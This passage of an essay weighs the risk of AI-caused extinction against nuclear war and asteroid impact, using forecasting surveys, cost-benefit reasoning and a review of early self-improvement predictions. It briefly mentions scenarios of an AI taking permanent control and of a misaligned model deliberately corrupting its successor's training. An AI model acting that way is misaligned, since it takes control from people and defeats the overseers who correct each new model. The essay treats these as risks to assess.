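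*None Dare Call Them Catastrophes*, an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, argues that even in the crater record, nobody could find traces of a 20-kilometre asteroid that hit the Earth within the last million years, because the impact would have left nobody to look. Surveys of asteroids now in orbit largely avoid this problem, so the estimates of asteroid risk are unusually reliable.

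The world had about 65,000 nuclear weapons in 1986 and 26,000 in 2007. Some studies estimated that an all-out nuclear war would kill between 35% and 77% of Americans and between 20% and 40% of Russians, before counting deaths from famine or economic collapse. The likelihood of such a war is much harder to estimate because none has happened. The best evidence comes from near misses. In January 1995, Russian officers mistook a Norwegian weather rocket for an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had a few minutes to decide whether to launch a nuclear attack. He correctly concluded that the radar was wrong.

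Woo (2021) argues in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* that near misses should be taken seriously because history could have gone differently, so a record with no disasters can still contain information about how close one came. But near misses are ambiguous evidence. The 1995 alarm shows that a weather rocket could bring a president within minutes of starting a war, and also that the last safeguard worked.

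Unlike asteroid impact and nuclear war, AI had no craters, arsenals or near misses from which to estimate the risk. Eurisko had stalled, and no program had escaped its makers' control in a way that endangered the public. Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledged that AI was "not an ongoing or imminent global catastrophic risk" and that it was more controversial than pandemics, but they thought general AI might be the main challenge to humanity's future. They also thought that studying only the risks with good statistics would mean ignoring some of the largest. That is a good reason to study AI, but it does not show how AI ranks against nuclear war or asteroid impact.

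### Do missing statistics make AI more worrying?

In his chapter, Yudkowsky conceded that nobody could use past records to give an AI catastrophe a small annual probability, as with asteroids, or use a well-tested theory to rule one out, as with physics experiments. He wrote that this made AI catastrophes "more worrisome, not less". His reasoning is sensible, because data on asteroids limit how high we can reasonably estimate their risk, and we have no such data for AI.

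Suppose someone thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is either 10% or one in a million, and finds both equally believable. The average is about 5%, almost entirely because of the higher figure. If the same person gives the 10% figure only one chance in a thousand of being right, the average falls to about 0.01%, nearly 500 times lower. No statistics determine how much weight the higher figure deserves, so AI can move from the top of a ranking to the middle or below without any new evidence. For asteroids, the evidence rules out a figure as high as 10%, so no such figure can raise the average.

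Without data, the risk estimate has no lower bound either. Yudkowsky was right that ignorance is no reason for comfort, and his remark supports finding out more, but it cannot show that AI is more dangerous than nuclear war.

Members of his own community made a similar complaint. *against "AI risk"*, a 2012 post on the discussion site LessWrong, asked why the Singularity Institute concentrated on AI disasters and paid much less attention to biotechnology, nanotechnology and destructive wars. It argued that, given what people knew, nobody could be confident that AI mattered most, even after a thorough analysis. Carl Shulman, who had worked with the Institute, replied that he had looked into nuclear winter, engineered disease, nanotechnology, asteroids, supervolcanoes and climate change, and had found nothing outside AI that was both comparably large and comparably neglected.

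Unlike Bostrom, Shulman compared risks by where extra effort would do the most good. Governments and large foundations already spent heavily on preventing epidemics, while hardly anyone worked on AI's goals. By this standard, work on a neglected danger can be the best use of additional money even if that danger is not the most probable one. Applying the standard still requires a rough idea of how large the danger is and whether more work would reduce it.

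Expert judgement is an imperfect substitute for data. Bostrom and Cirkovic noted that physicists who assess the safety of particle experiments belong to a profession that wants the experiments to go ahead. AI researchers had a similar interest in playing down the danger. The Institute had the opposite interest, because it asked donors to support its work on the danger.

### How the three dangers differ

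Even without probabilities, it is possible to compare how each disaster would unfold and what people could do about it.

| | Asteroid impact | Nuclear war | Self-improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could survivors recover? | Probably, unless the object was very large | Disputed, though there would probably be survivors | Perhaps not at all |
| How much warning? | Years, if astronomers have mapped the object | Minutes, once missiles are in the air | Possibly none |
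| Who would have to act? | One country with a space programme might be enough | The states with nuclear weapons | Whoever could build such an AI |
| Could the technology prevent other disasters? | Hardly | A bomb might deflect an asteroid | Possibly most of them |

Bostrom thought that some people could survive even an all-out nuclear war. Shulman reported that specialists in nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, had told him extinction was very unlikely even after a global war. The eruption of Toba, a volcano in Indonesia, about 75,000 years ago offers some support for this view, because humans survived effects comparable to some nuclear winter scenarios. According to one theory, which later research has weakened, the eruption reduced the human population to about 4,000. If so, that many people were enough for the species to survive.

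Bostrom worried that rebuilding an industrial civilisation would be harder because people had already used up the coal, oil and ores that are easiest to reach. Shulman thought recovery was likely, because ruined cities would contain more accessible metals than any mine, and water power and plant fuels could replace some of the coal. Another participant objected that water power works only in certain places, that plant fuels hold less energy, and that most people know little about technology outside their own jobs. No industrial society has ever had to start again, so neither side could cite a historical case.

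A third participant doubted that recovery should matter so much. If 99% of people died and the rest lived as hunter-gatherers for several thousand years, people alive today would hardly consider the result better than extinction. This is a fair objection to ranking disasters only by whether they are permanent.

An AI catastrophe might not leave survivors to rebuild. Bostrom and Cirkovic wrote that with superintelligence people may be "completely safe or altogether doomed", with little in between. In their volume, Hanson suggested keeping enough people to repopulate the Earth in a well-stocked refuge, perhaps deep in a mine. Such a refuge might help after an impact or a nuclear war, but not against an AI that kept looking for people or resources. Scientists can also learn about large asteroids from small ones, but a hard takeoff might allow no smaller accidents to learn from.

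### Who would have to act?

An asteroid is the easiest of the three dangers for one country to deal with. Bostrom thought a rocket carrying a nuclear bomb would have a good chance of diverting one if astronomers found it early enough. This would require no sacrifice except money. Reducing the danger of nuclear war requires agreement between rivals, but few states have nuclear weapons, and making them requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which inspectors can look for.

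Yudkowsky thought that AI would be harder to control because its raw materials were already everywhere, even in wristwatches and dishwashers, and only the knowledge of how to build it was missing. He compared this to a world in which enriched uranium already powered cars and ships before anyone had thought of a chain reaction. The comparison fits today's leading models less well, because training them takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to locate than household devices. It may fit better later if the same abilities can run on ordinary computers.

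Bostrom argued that if a single country could endanger everyone and persuasion failed to make it accept controls, a powerful nation or coalition might have to use force against it. His example was nanotechnology, but the reasoning would apply equally to AI. This reasoning is dangerous when the threat is speculative, because a mistaken belief about a new technology could start a war, possibly a nuclear one.

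### Which technology should come first?

AI had potential benefits to weigh against its harm, while asteroids and nuclear war offered few, which is why Yudkowsky called his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom wanted superintelligence to come before nanotechnology. He argued that it could advise on policy and speed up defences, and that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. He used the term "differential technological development" for the general idea of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

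As an invented example, suppose that nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 20% risk of extinction, and that a superintelligence that turned out well would remove the danger from nanotechnology. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both, and the total risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. Even if the delay gave researchers time to halve the risk from AI, the total would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28%.

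Waiting becomes the better choice if the other danger is small enough. With a 5% risk from nanotechnology, the total risk from waiting would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 14.5%, which is lower than the risk from hurrying. The case for early superintelligence therefore depended on another disaster being both likely and close. The argument used nanotechnology, first on Bostrom's list, as that disaster. It could not have used asteroids, because a large impact within a few decades is so unlikely.

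### Judgements from outside the community

Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, brought the subject of global catastrophe to a wide audience with his book *Our Final Century* (2003). He worried particularly that small groups might misuse biotechnology. In his foreword to the 2008 volume, he expected such threats within ten or twenty years and mentioned AI only among possibilities for later in the century. He advised readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas that seem close to science fiction. Rees did not come close to ranking AI beside nuclear war, but he was a leading scientist who thought the subject deserved attention.

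The American judge Richard Posner approached catastrophe through law and economics. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of his book *Catastrophe* (2004), described its subject as events with extreme consequences and "indeterminate probabilities". His main examples included asteroid strikes, abrupt climate change and pandemics started by terrorists, but not AI. In *Panic & predictability*, an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, Posner complained that NASA spent only $4 million of its annual budget of more than $10 billion on mapping dangerous asteroids. He thought it was a bad mistake to ignore a disaster because it had never happened. His chapter in the volume, Posner (2008), mentions the asteroid that exploded over Siberia in 1908 with the force of a hydrogen bomb.

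Posner suggested checking whether society spends enough on a danger by dividing the yearly spending by the loss the danger would cause. The result is an "implied probability", the yearly chance at which the spending would roughly match the expected loss. If an impact that killed a billion people counts as a loss of $1,000 trillion, or a million dollars per death, NASA's $4 million implies a chance of one in 250 million a year. Bostrom cited an estimate that an object at least a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every half-million years, which is 500 times as often. Not every such impact would kill a billion people, but the gap suggests that NASA was spending too little. Bostrom and Cirkovic warned that the method fails when a small sum already pays for every useful precaution.

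The same division would give a tiny implied probability for AI, because so few people worked on the problem. But AI has no equivalent of the asteroid impact rate to compare that figure with, so the result cannot show whether the spending was too low.

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), published in *Risk Analysis*, Jason Matheny assessed whether defending the Earth against an extinction-level asteroid would be worth the cost. He argued that preventing even a very improbable extinction could be very good value, because it would protect all the people who might live later. To illustrate the method with round numbers that are not Matheny's, suppose a defence costs $10 billion and reduces the chance of extinction by one in ten million. If ten billion people would otherwise be alive at any time for the next million years, the defence saves a billion years of life on average, at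 $10 per year. If only the ten billion people already alive count, and each has forty years left, it saves 40,000 years on average, at $250,000 per year.

The value placed on future people makes a 25,000-fold difference, for AI as much as for asteroids. But the estimate of how much safety the money buys does not carry over to AI. Engineers can work out roughly what a given telescope or rocket would achieve, but nobody could say how far a million dollars of research on Friendly AI would reduce the danger, or whether publicity for the research might bring dangerous AI closer.

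Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a society facing several possible catastrophes may not be right to avert them all, even if averting each one would be worth the cost on its own. Averting one catastrophe makes people poorer and changes how much averting the next is worth to them. A proper ranking would therefore have to consider AI, nuclear war and asteroids together.

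*Global Catastrophic Risks*, published by Oxford University Press in 2008, covered AI, nuclear war and asteroid impact but did not rank them. Thirteen of its 22 chapters dealt with particular dangers, including one each on these three. The editors put impacts under risks from nature, nuclear war under hostile acts, and AI under unintended consequences. They warned readers not to treat the number of pages as a measure of how serious a danger was, and said that their selection leaned towards smaller risks that scientists had studied more. Inclusion in the book gave the argument about AI a respectability it had lacked, but it was not an independent endorsement, because Yudkowsky, who wrote the chapter, was already the argument's leading advocate.

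The volume also cited a 2005 survey by the insurer Swiss Re, in which executives of multinational companies ranked computer-related risk first, natural disasters seventh and terrorism tenth. The executives were considering threats to their own companies' finances rather than uninsurable risks such as extinction.

Reviewers welcomed the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* but noticed how uneven its subjects were. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a review with the same title, called it "risk assessment meets science fiction". Baum (2009), in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks*, was glad the editors had included AI and nanotechnology, which had little institutional support, though he described AI as very difficult to assess. He argued that people could work out which danger was most pressing only by studying several together. He thought the most glaring gap in method was the lack of a chapter on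 systematic ways of collecting expert opinion.

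## What probabilities have been put on the three risks?

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports how likely some participants at a July 2008 conference in Oxford thought various disasters were before 2100. Their median guess was a 5% chance of human extinction from superintelligent AI and a 1% chance from nuclear war.

The estimated probability of a disaster that killed at least a billion people was 10% for nuclear war and 5% for AI. The estimate for human extinction from AI was also 5%, which suggests that many participants thought an AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone. The questionnaire did not include asteroids, but participants suggested them as an additional risk.

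Sandberg and Bostrom advised treating the results with caution. They did not report how many people answered, and they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. People who attend a four-day conference on global catastrophe are also more likely than most to expect one, and Yudkowsky was among the speakers. The survey is a useful record of what people close to the argument believed in 2008, but weak evidence about the risks.

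### Ord's estimates and the forecasting tournament

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI with goals that conflict with people's, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet. Like Bostrom, he counted some outcomes in which people survive as existential catastrophes.

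*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that his numbers are neither precise nor completely objective, and are meant only to be of "the right order of magnitude". If his figure for AI were ten times too high and his figure for nuclear war ten times too low, both risks would be 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a more systematic attempt, a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurately predicting events up to about two years ahead. Participants wrote out their reasons, argued in teams, and could win money for persuading others.

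For distant dates, the organisers rewarded participants who correctly predicted the other participants' answers, because it was impractical to wait until 2100 to pay a prize and nobody could collect one after an extinction. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

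### Surveys of AI researchers and safety specialists

In 2023, AI researchers answered a similar question about the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports 1,321 responses, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so the median does not represent a consensus. The question also set no time limit for this outcome. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defends the result in its *FAQ* by pointing out that researchers saw four versions of the question. Three versions had a median of 5% and the fourth had a median of 10%.

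*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a standing panel that the institute behind the tournament started in June 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The organisers asked about a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a fast one, in which it equals or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. The median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the fast one. In the fast scenario, the median for a catastrophe of that size from any cause, including AI, was 15%.

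People with a much stronger connection to the subject gave higher figures. In February 2026, 59 attendees of a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports a median of 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

The table sets the main estimates side by side. All are medians except Ord's.

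| Date | Respondents | Outcome | Time span | AI | Nuclear war | Asteroids or nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Oxford conference participants | Extinction | To 2100 | 5% | 1% | Not asked |
| 2008 | Oxford conference participants | At least a billion deaths | To 2100 | 5% | 10% | Not asked |
| 2020 | Ord | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0001% (asteroids and comets) |
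| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction | To 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.0043% (natural disasters) |
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Over 10% of people die within five years | To 2100 | 2.13% | 4% | 0.05% (natural disasters) |
| 2022 | Experts on each danger | Extinction | To 2100 | 3% | 0.55% | – |
| 2022 | AI experts | Over 10% of people die within five years | To 2100 | 12% | – | – |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No limit | 5% | Not asked | Not asked |
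| February 2026 | AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | To 2100 | 25% | Not asked | Not asked |
| May–June 2026 | Expert panel | Over 10% of people die within five years | To 2100 | 2% or 10%, depending on AI progress | – | – |

The probabilities differ enormously, but most of the estimates give similar ratios between AI and nuclear war. The conference participants, the superforecasters and the experts all thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The conference participants and the superforecasters thought nuclear war about twice as likely as AI to cause mass death. Ord, however, rated AI a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. Hadshar, in an analysis written with the institute, states that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between the risks, but the figures support this only for nuclear war and natural disasters.

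### The asteroid calculation

At the rate Bostrom cited, one impact by an object at least a kilometre wide every 500,000 years, the chance in an average century is

100 ÷ 500,000 = 0.0002, or 0.02%.

Most impacts by kilometre-wide asteroids would not cause extinction. Such an impact could devastate a region and fill the air with dust, ruining harvests elsewhere, but many people would probably survive. The object that struck off the coast of Mexico 66 million years ago was about ten kilometres wide. It burned everything within 1,000 kilometres, according to *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)*. Some small mammals survived even that impact. If an object that large hits about once every 100 million years, the chance of one hitting in an average century is about one in a million.

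Astronomers have now found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Only the undiscovered 5% could still hit in that time, so the chance of an impact falls from 0.02% to 0.001%, or one in 100,000. If a tenth of those impacts would kill everyone, which is probably too pessimistic, the risk of extinction is one in a million, the same as Ord's figure.

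Surveys help less with comets from the outer solar system, which can appear with only months of warning, but such comets hit the Earth far less often than asteroids do. The superforecasters' higher figure of 0.0043% also covers other natural disasters, such as supervolcano eruptions.

### Two probabilities for nuclear war

History helps a little in estimating the chance of a nuclear war. Participants at a 2008 conference gave a 30% chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a million people by 2100, or about 0.4% a year.

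If the chance of such a war had been 0.4% in every year since 1945, the world would have had a 72% chance of avoiding one for the 81 years to 2026. At 4% a year, it would have had only a 4% chance. The record is therefore a good reason to doubt an annual risk as high as 4%, but it doesn't show whether the risk is closer to 0.4% or 0.1%. A single yearly figure is also a simplification, because the danger has changed along with arsenals and governments.

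The chance that such a war would kill everyone depends mostly on nuclear winter. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues modelled its effect on food supplies and estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Most would starve in countries that no bomb had hit, because growing seasons would be shorter.

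These totals depend on how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a smaller exchange between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to wash it out, so the climate barely changed. Xia and colleagues also assumed that international trade in food would stop. Stockpiles and emergency crops might save many people, but a collapse of public order might add to the deaths.

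Even in the worst of these estimates, more than a billion people survive. Nuclear winter makes mass death much more likely than the blasts alone would suggest, but it does not make extinction likely. The superforecasters' answers reflect this. Dividing their median for extinction by their median for catastrophe gives about a 2% chance that a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone, compared with about 18% for an AI catastrophe of the same size. This is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters thought, because it divides one median by another.

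### What does a 5% chance of extinction mean?

There are no past AI catastrophes of this kind to count, so a probability of 5% is a degree of belief. Someone who holds it should be about as worried as if the outcome depended on drawing the one marked card from a pack of twenty. Such numbers are useful because they reveal disagreements that words like "possible" or "serious" hide, and because anyone who divides a budget between dangers is already comparing them implicitly.

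Ord estimated his probabilities by starting with an initial impression of each risk and adjusting it to fit the scientific evidence. He preferred this to treating a risk as negligible until there was strong evidence of it, which could lead people to underestimate a new danger. But when there is little evidence, the initial impression determines most of the result.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose one person starts with a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe and another with 0.1%. Both then see evidence that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, which multiplies each person's odds by five. The first person's odds go from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of 36%, and the second person's go from 1:999 to 5:999, or 0.5%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the first person's probability is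 still about seventy times the second's.

The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates. In one public survey connected with the tournament, the median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very rare events. One of the institute's employees expected, plausibly, that superforecasters and experts would be less suggestible than the public. But the tournament's briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which may have influenced their answers.

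Close agreement can also be misleading. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 survey's question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. But the models had learned from human writing that may well include the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so their agreement adds almost nothing to the human estimates.

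### Why do the groups differ so much?

The estimates depend partly on who takes part. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Just over half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case from a survey of an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the risk was 50.5%, on a question adapted from one to which AI researchers had given a median answer of 5%.

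*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. His estimate deserves attention because people who work on AI safety know more about the systems than most forecasters do. But they chose the job partly because they were worried, so their worry is not independent confirmation of the danger.

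Different expectations about AI progress explain another part of the gap. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that general AI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was now six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so most of the disagreement remained even when both groups assumed the same technology.

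The superforecasters underestimated AI progress. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

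The institute found no link between accuracy on these short-range questions and any particular view of long-term risk, so the results don't show that the experts were also right about extinction. Over all the resolved questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. A forecaster can misjudge how soon AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right that it won't kill everyone. The results are a better reason to distrust the superforecasters' very low figures for the next few years, which depended partly on the expectation of slow progress.

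Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also tended to give lower risk estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%. Predicting others' answers well may be a sign of good judgement, but superforecasters did well mainly by predicting one another, and they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts together.

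The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the range. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The average of these two numbers shouldn't be treated as a measurement, because the groups have incompatible views of what AI will do.

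### Extinction or mass death?

The superforecasters' figures make AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction, but about half as likely to cause mass death. Mass death is the fairer comparison because it means much the same thing in both cases, it matters to people alive today whatever they think about future generations, and forecasters can draw on past wars and famines. To estimate the risk of extinction, they must judge whether a disaster would reach the last few thousand people on remote islands, and they know very little about how likely that is. Several teams in the tournament argued that an AI would have little reason to seek out and kill those last survivors.

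But neither measure covers everything that worried Bostrom and Yudkowsky. An AI might take permanent control and leave most people alive. Ord would count this as an existential catastrophe, but it fits neither outcome in the tournament. Surveys that add "disempowerment" to the question are meant to include this case, but the addition makes the question vaguer. One respondent at the 2026 summit put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

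The forecasters' spending priorities did not simply follow their probability estimates. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. After the tournament, it asked how to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the risks, and superforecasters put nuclear weapons first. As Hadshar suggests, they may have thought, like Shulman, that work on AI risk was underfunded.

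### The 2023 statement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of 30 May 2023 is the most prominent endorsement of the comparison with nuclear war. Its single sentence calls reducing the danger of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories on the day it was published.

The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Shane Legg also signed, as did Eric Horvitz, co-chair of the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009, and Alan Robock, one of the scientists behind the nuclear winter estimates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed.

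The list of signatories shows how widely the idea had spread since the 2000s. It is better evidence that informed people took the danger seriously than that they agreed on its size. The press release carried the headline that the risk was "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the sentence they signed gives no probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at 1% could sign it as readily as someone who put it at 50%.

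The center kept the statement to one sentence so that people with different views could sign it. The sentence does not mention self-improvement, superintelligence, or asteroid impact, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky had often set beside AI. It also contains no date or proposal for what governments or companies should do, so the heads of the leading AI companies could endorse it and keep building more capable systems. It omits the harm AI was already doing, though the press release called for action on that as well. Critics cited in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that attention to speculative disasters draws research and regulation away from present problems such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

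## How well have the early predictions about self-improvement held up?

By late 2026, AI models were writing most of the code at the companies that build them and doing part of the research. No AI yet improves itself without people, but enough has happened to check six of the early predictions.

| Prediction | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Programming would suit AI especially well | Borne out | AI writes over 80% of the approved code at one leading company |
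| A small private team could build a self-improving AI | Mistaken | The leading companies spend many billions of dollars |
| New insight would matter more than hardware | Mostly mistaken | The best ideas paid off only on very large computers |
| The AI would edit its own source code | Mistaken about the main route | Models mostly help to train their successors |
| It would not stay long in the human range | Undecided | Models are still above people at some tasks and below them at others |
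| The rise would be sudden | Undecided | Progress at one company has roughly doubled in speed, but nobody knows whether it will keep accelerating |

### Programming came early

In 2002 Yudkowsky thought an AI might beat people at programming before it equalled them at anything else. He had the order slightly wrong, since language models could write a passable essay before they could write a reliable program. But programming was one of the first skilled jobs in which they took over much of the work. The AI company Anthropic reported in June 2026 that AI's share of its approved code had risen from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 (*When AI builds itself*, cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026).

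The advantage came from training rather than from the built-in sense for code that Yudkowsky expected. Models learned from a vast amount of human code. A computer can also run a program and immediately check whether it works, so a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. Much of AI research happens on computers and has similarly clear measures of success, which is why Chan and colleagues think AI may automate it before most other work.

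The amount of code a company ships is a poor measure of how much faster its research goes. Techstrong's *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic ships eight times as much code per engineer per quarter as it did in 2021–2025. Suppose an engineer used to spend half the week writing code and half deciding what to write, and every piece of code still needs the same amount of deciding. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the engineer could only double their output. An eightfold rise means either that AI has sped up the deciding too, or that engineers now produce more code per decision, some of it less valuable. Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR used a similar model to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers had become, but noted that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and his conclusion.

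### Large budgets and large computers

In his 2000 plan, Yudkowsky estimated that his project would cost about $400,000 to start and run for three years. According to Techstrong, the start-up Recursive raised $650 million in May 2026, about 1,600 times as much. The leading companies spend far more. Chan and colleagues write that these companies' investment is larger, as a share of the American economy, than that of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. No small team has come close to building a leading model on a budget like Yudkowsky's, though one might still find a much cheaper method.

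Most of the money goes to computing power, which the Institute had expected to be plentiful by the time anyone found the right software. But researchers in the 2010s found that neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, kept improving as they grew. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that a language model's errors fall along a smooth curve as its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it increase. A company could then estimate how much better a larger model would be before paying for it.

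New ideas still mattered. The most important was probably the transformer, a network design published by Google researchers in 2017 and used in nearly all leading language models since. But Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the transformer brings large gains only with a great deal of computing power, and fairly small ones without it, so someone who had thought of it in 2002 would probably have seen little benefit. Better software now doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months, or roughly sixfold a year. Insight and hardware have therefore both contributed a great deal, and the mistake in the early predictions was to assume that the necessary hardware would already exist when the insight came.

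Yudkowsky made a better guess in 2001, when he warned that brute force could make up for a lack of understanding. That fairly describes large trained models, whose makers know how to produce them but can explain only a little of what happens inside.

Computers built for training can also run copies of the finished model, so there is a hardware overhang after all. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, where a token is a word or part of one. In a set of research tests, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they say this could be off by a factor of about ten in either direction. The calculation assumes that the AIs work as well as experts, that they need no more computing power to run than today's models, and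 that all of OpenAI's computing power goes to research rather than to serving customers.

### Training a successor

A seed AI was supposed to read, understand and rewrite its own source code. But the program that runs a large trained model is short, and nearly all the model's abilities depend on the numbers set by training. Neither people nor models can make a model much more capable by reading those numbers and changing them directly. Models instead help improve AI by writing the code for training runs, producing training data, running experiments and looking for faults.

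Some smaller programs do rewrite themselves. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, is a coding assistant built around a language model. It edits its own tools and working methods, tests each new version on programming problems, and keeps a collection of versions to build on. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but relies on tests, whereas he required proofs. Techstrong reports that its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. This is much closer to the original idea, and a better result than Eurisko's. But the language model inside the program stayed the same, so the program learned to make better use of the model's abilities but could not increase them.

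Self-improvement through successor models is slower because of the training delays that Ord analyses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. It also gives people more chances to intervene, because someone has to approve the training run, pay for it and decide whether to use the result. These delays may shrink if companies rely more on adjusting existing models.

The change also affects the argument about goals. Yudkowsky and his colleagues expected an AI to keep its goal through every rewrite, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. That is easier to imagine for a program whose goal is written in its code. A trained model has no line of code stating its goal that it could copy into its successor. It would have to train the successor to share its goals, and its makers have not worked out how to do that reliably. With each new model, the makers could therefore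 correct bad goals or accidentally introduce them. Chan and colleagues also worry that a model with bad goals could deliberately corrupt the training of the next one.

### Years in the human range

Yudkowsky's illustration had an AI crossing the range of human intelligence within a month or so. Language models have taken much longer. They could pass some professional exams by 2023, but Chan and colleagues note that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

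AI models are improving quickly, however. METR rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time skilled people take. That length at first doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three. In 2023 models could reliably handle only research tasks that take an expert a few seconds, while the best models now complete some that take hours or days.

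Running a project is much harder than completing a single task. A model with an even chance of completing each step of a five-step project without help would complete all five only about 3% of the time. A model can do better if it notices its mistakes and tries again. Otherwise, a person has to find the step that failed.

Three or four years is short compared with the thirty years that chess programs spent within the range of human players, but long compared with the weeks or months in the most dramatic early scenarios. The prediction remains open because models have not yet moved beyond the human range in research as a whole.

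### How much faster has the research become?

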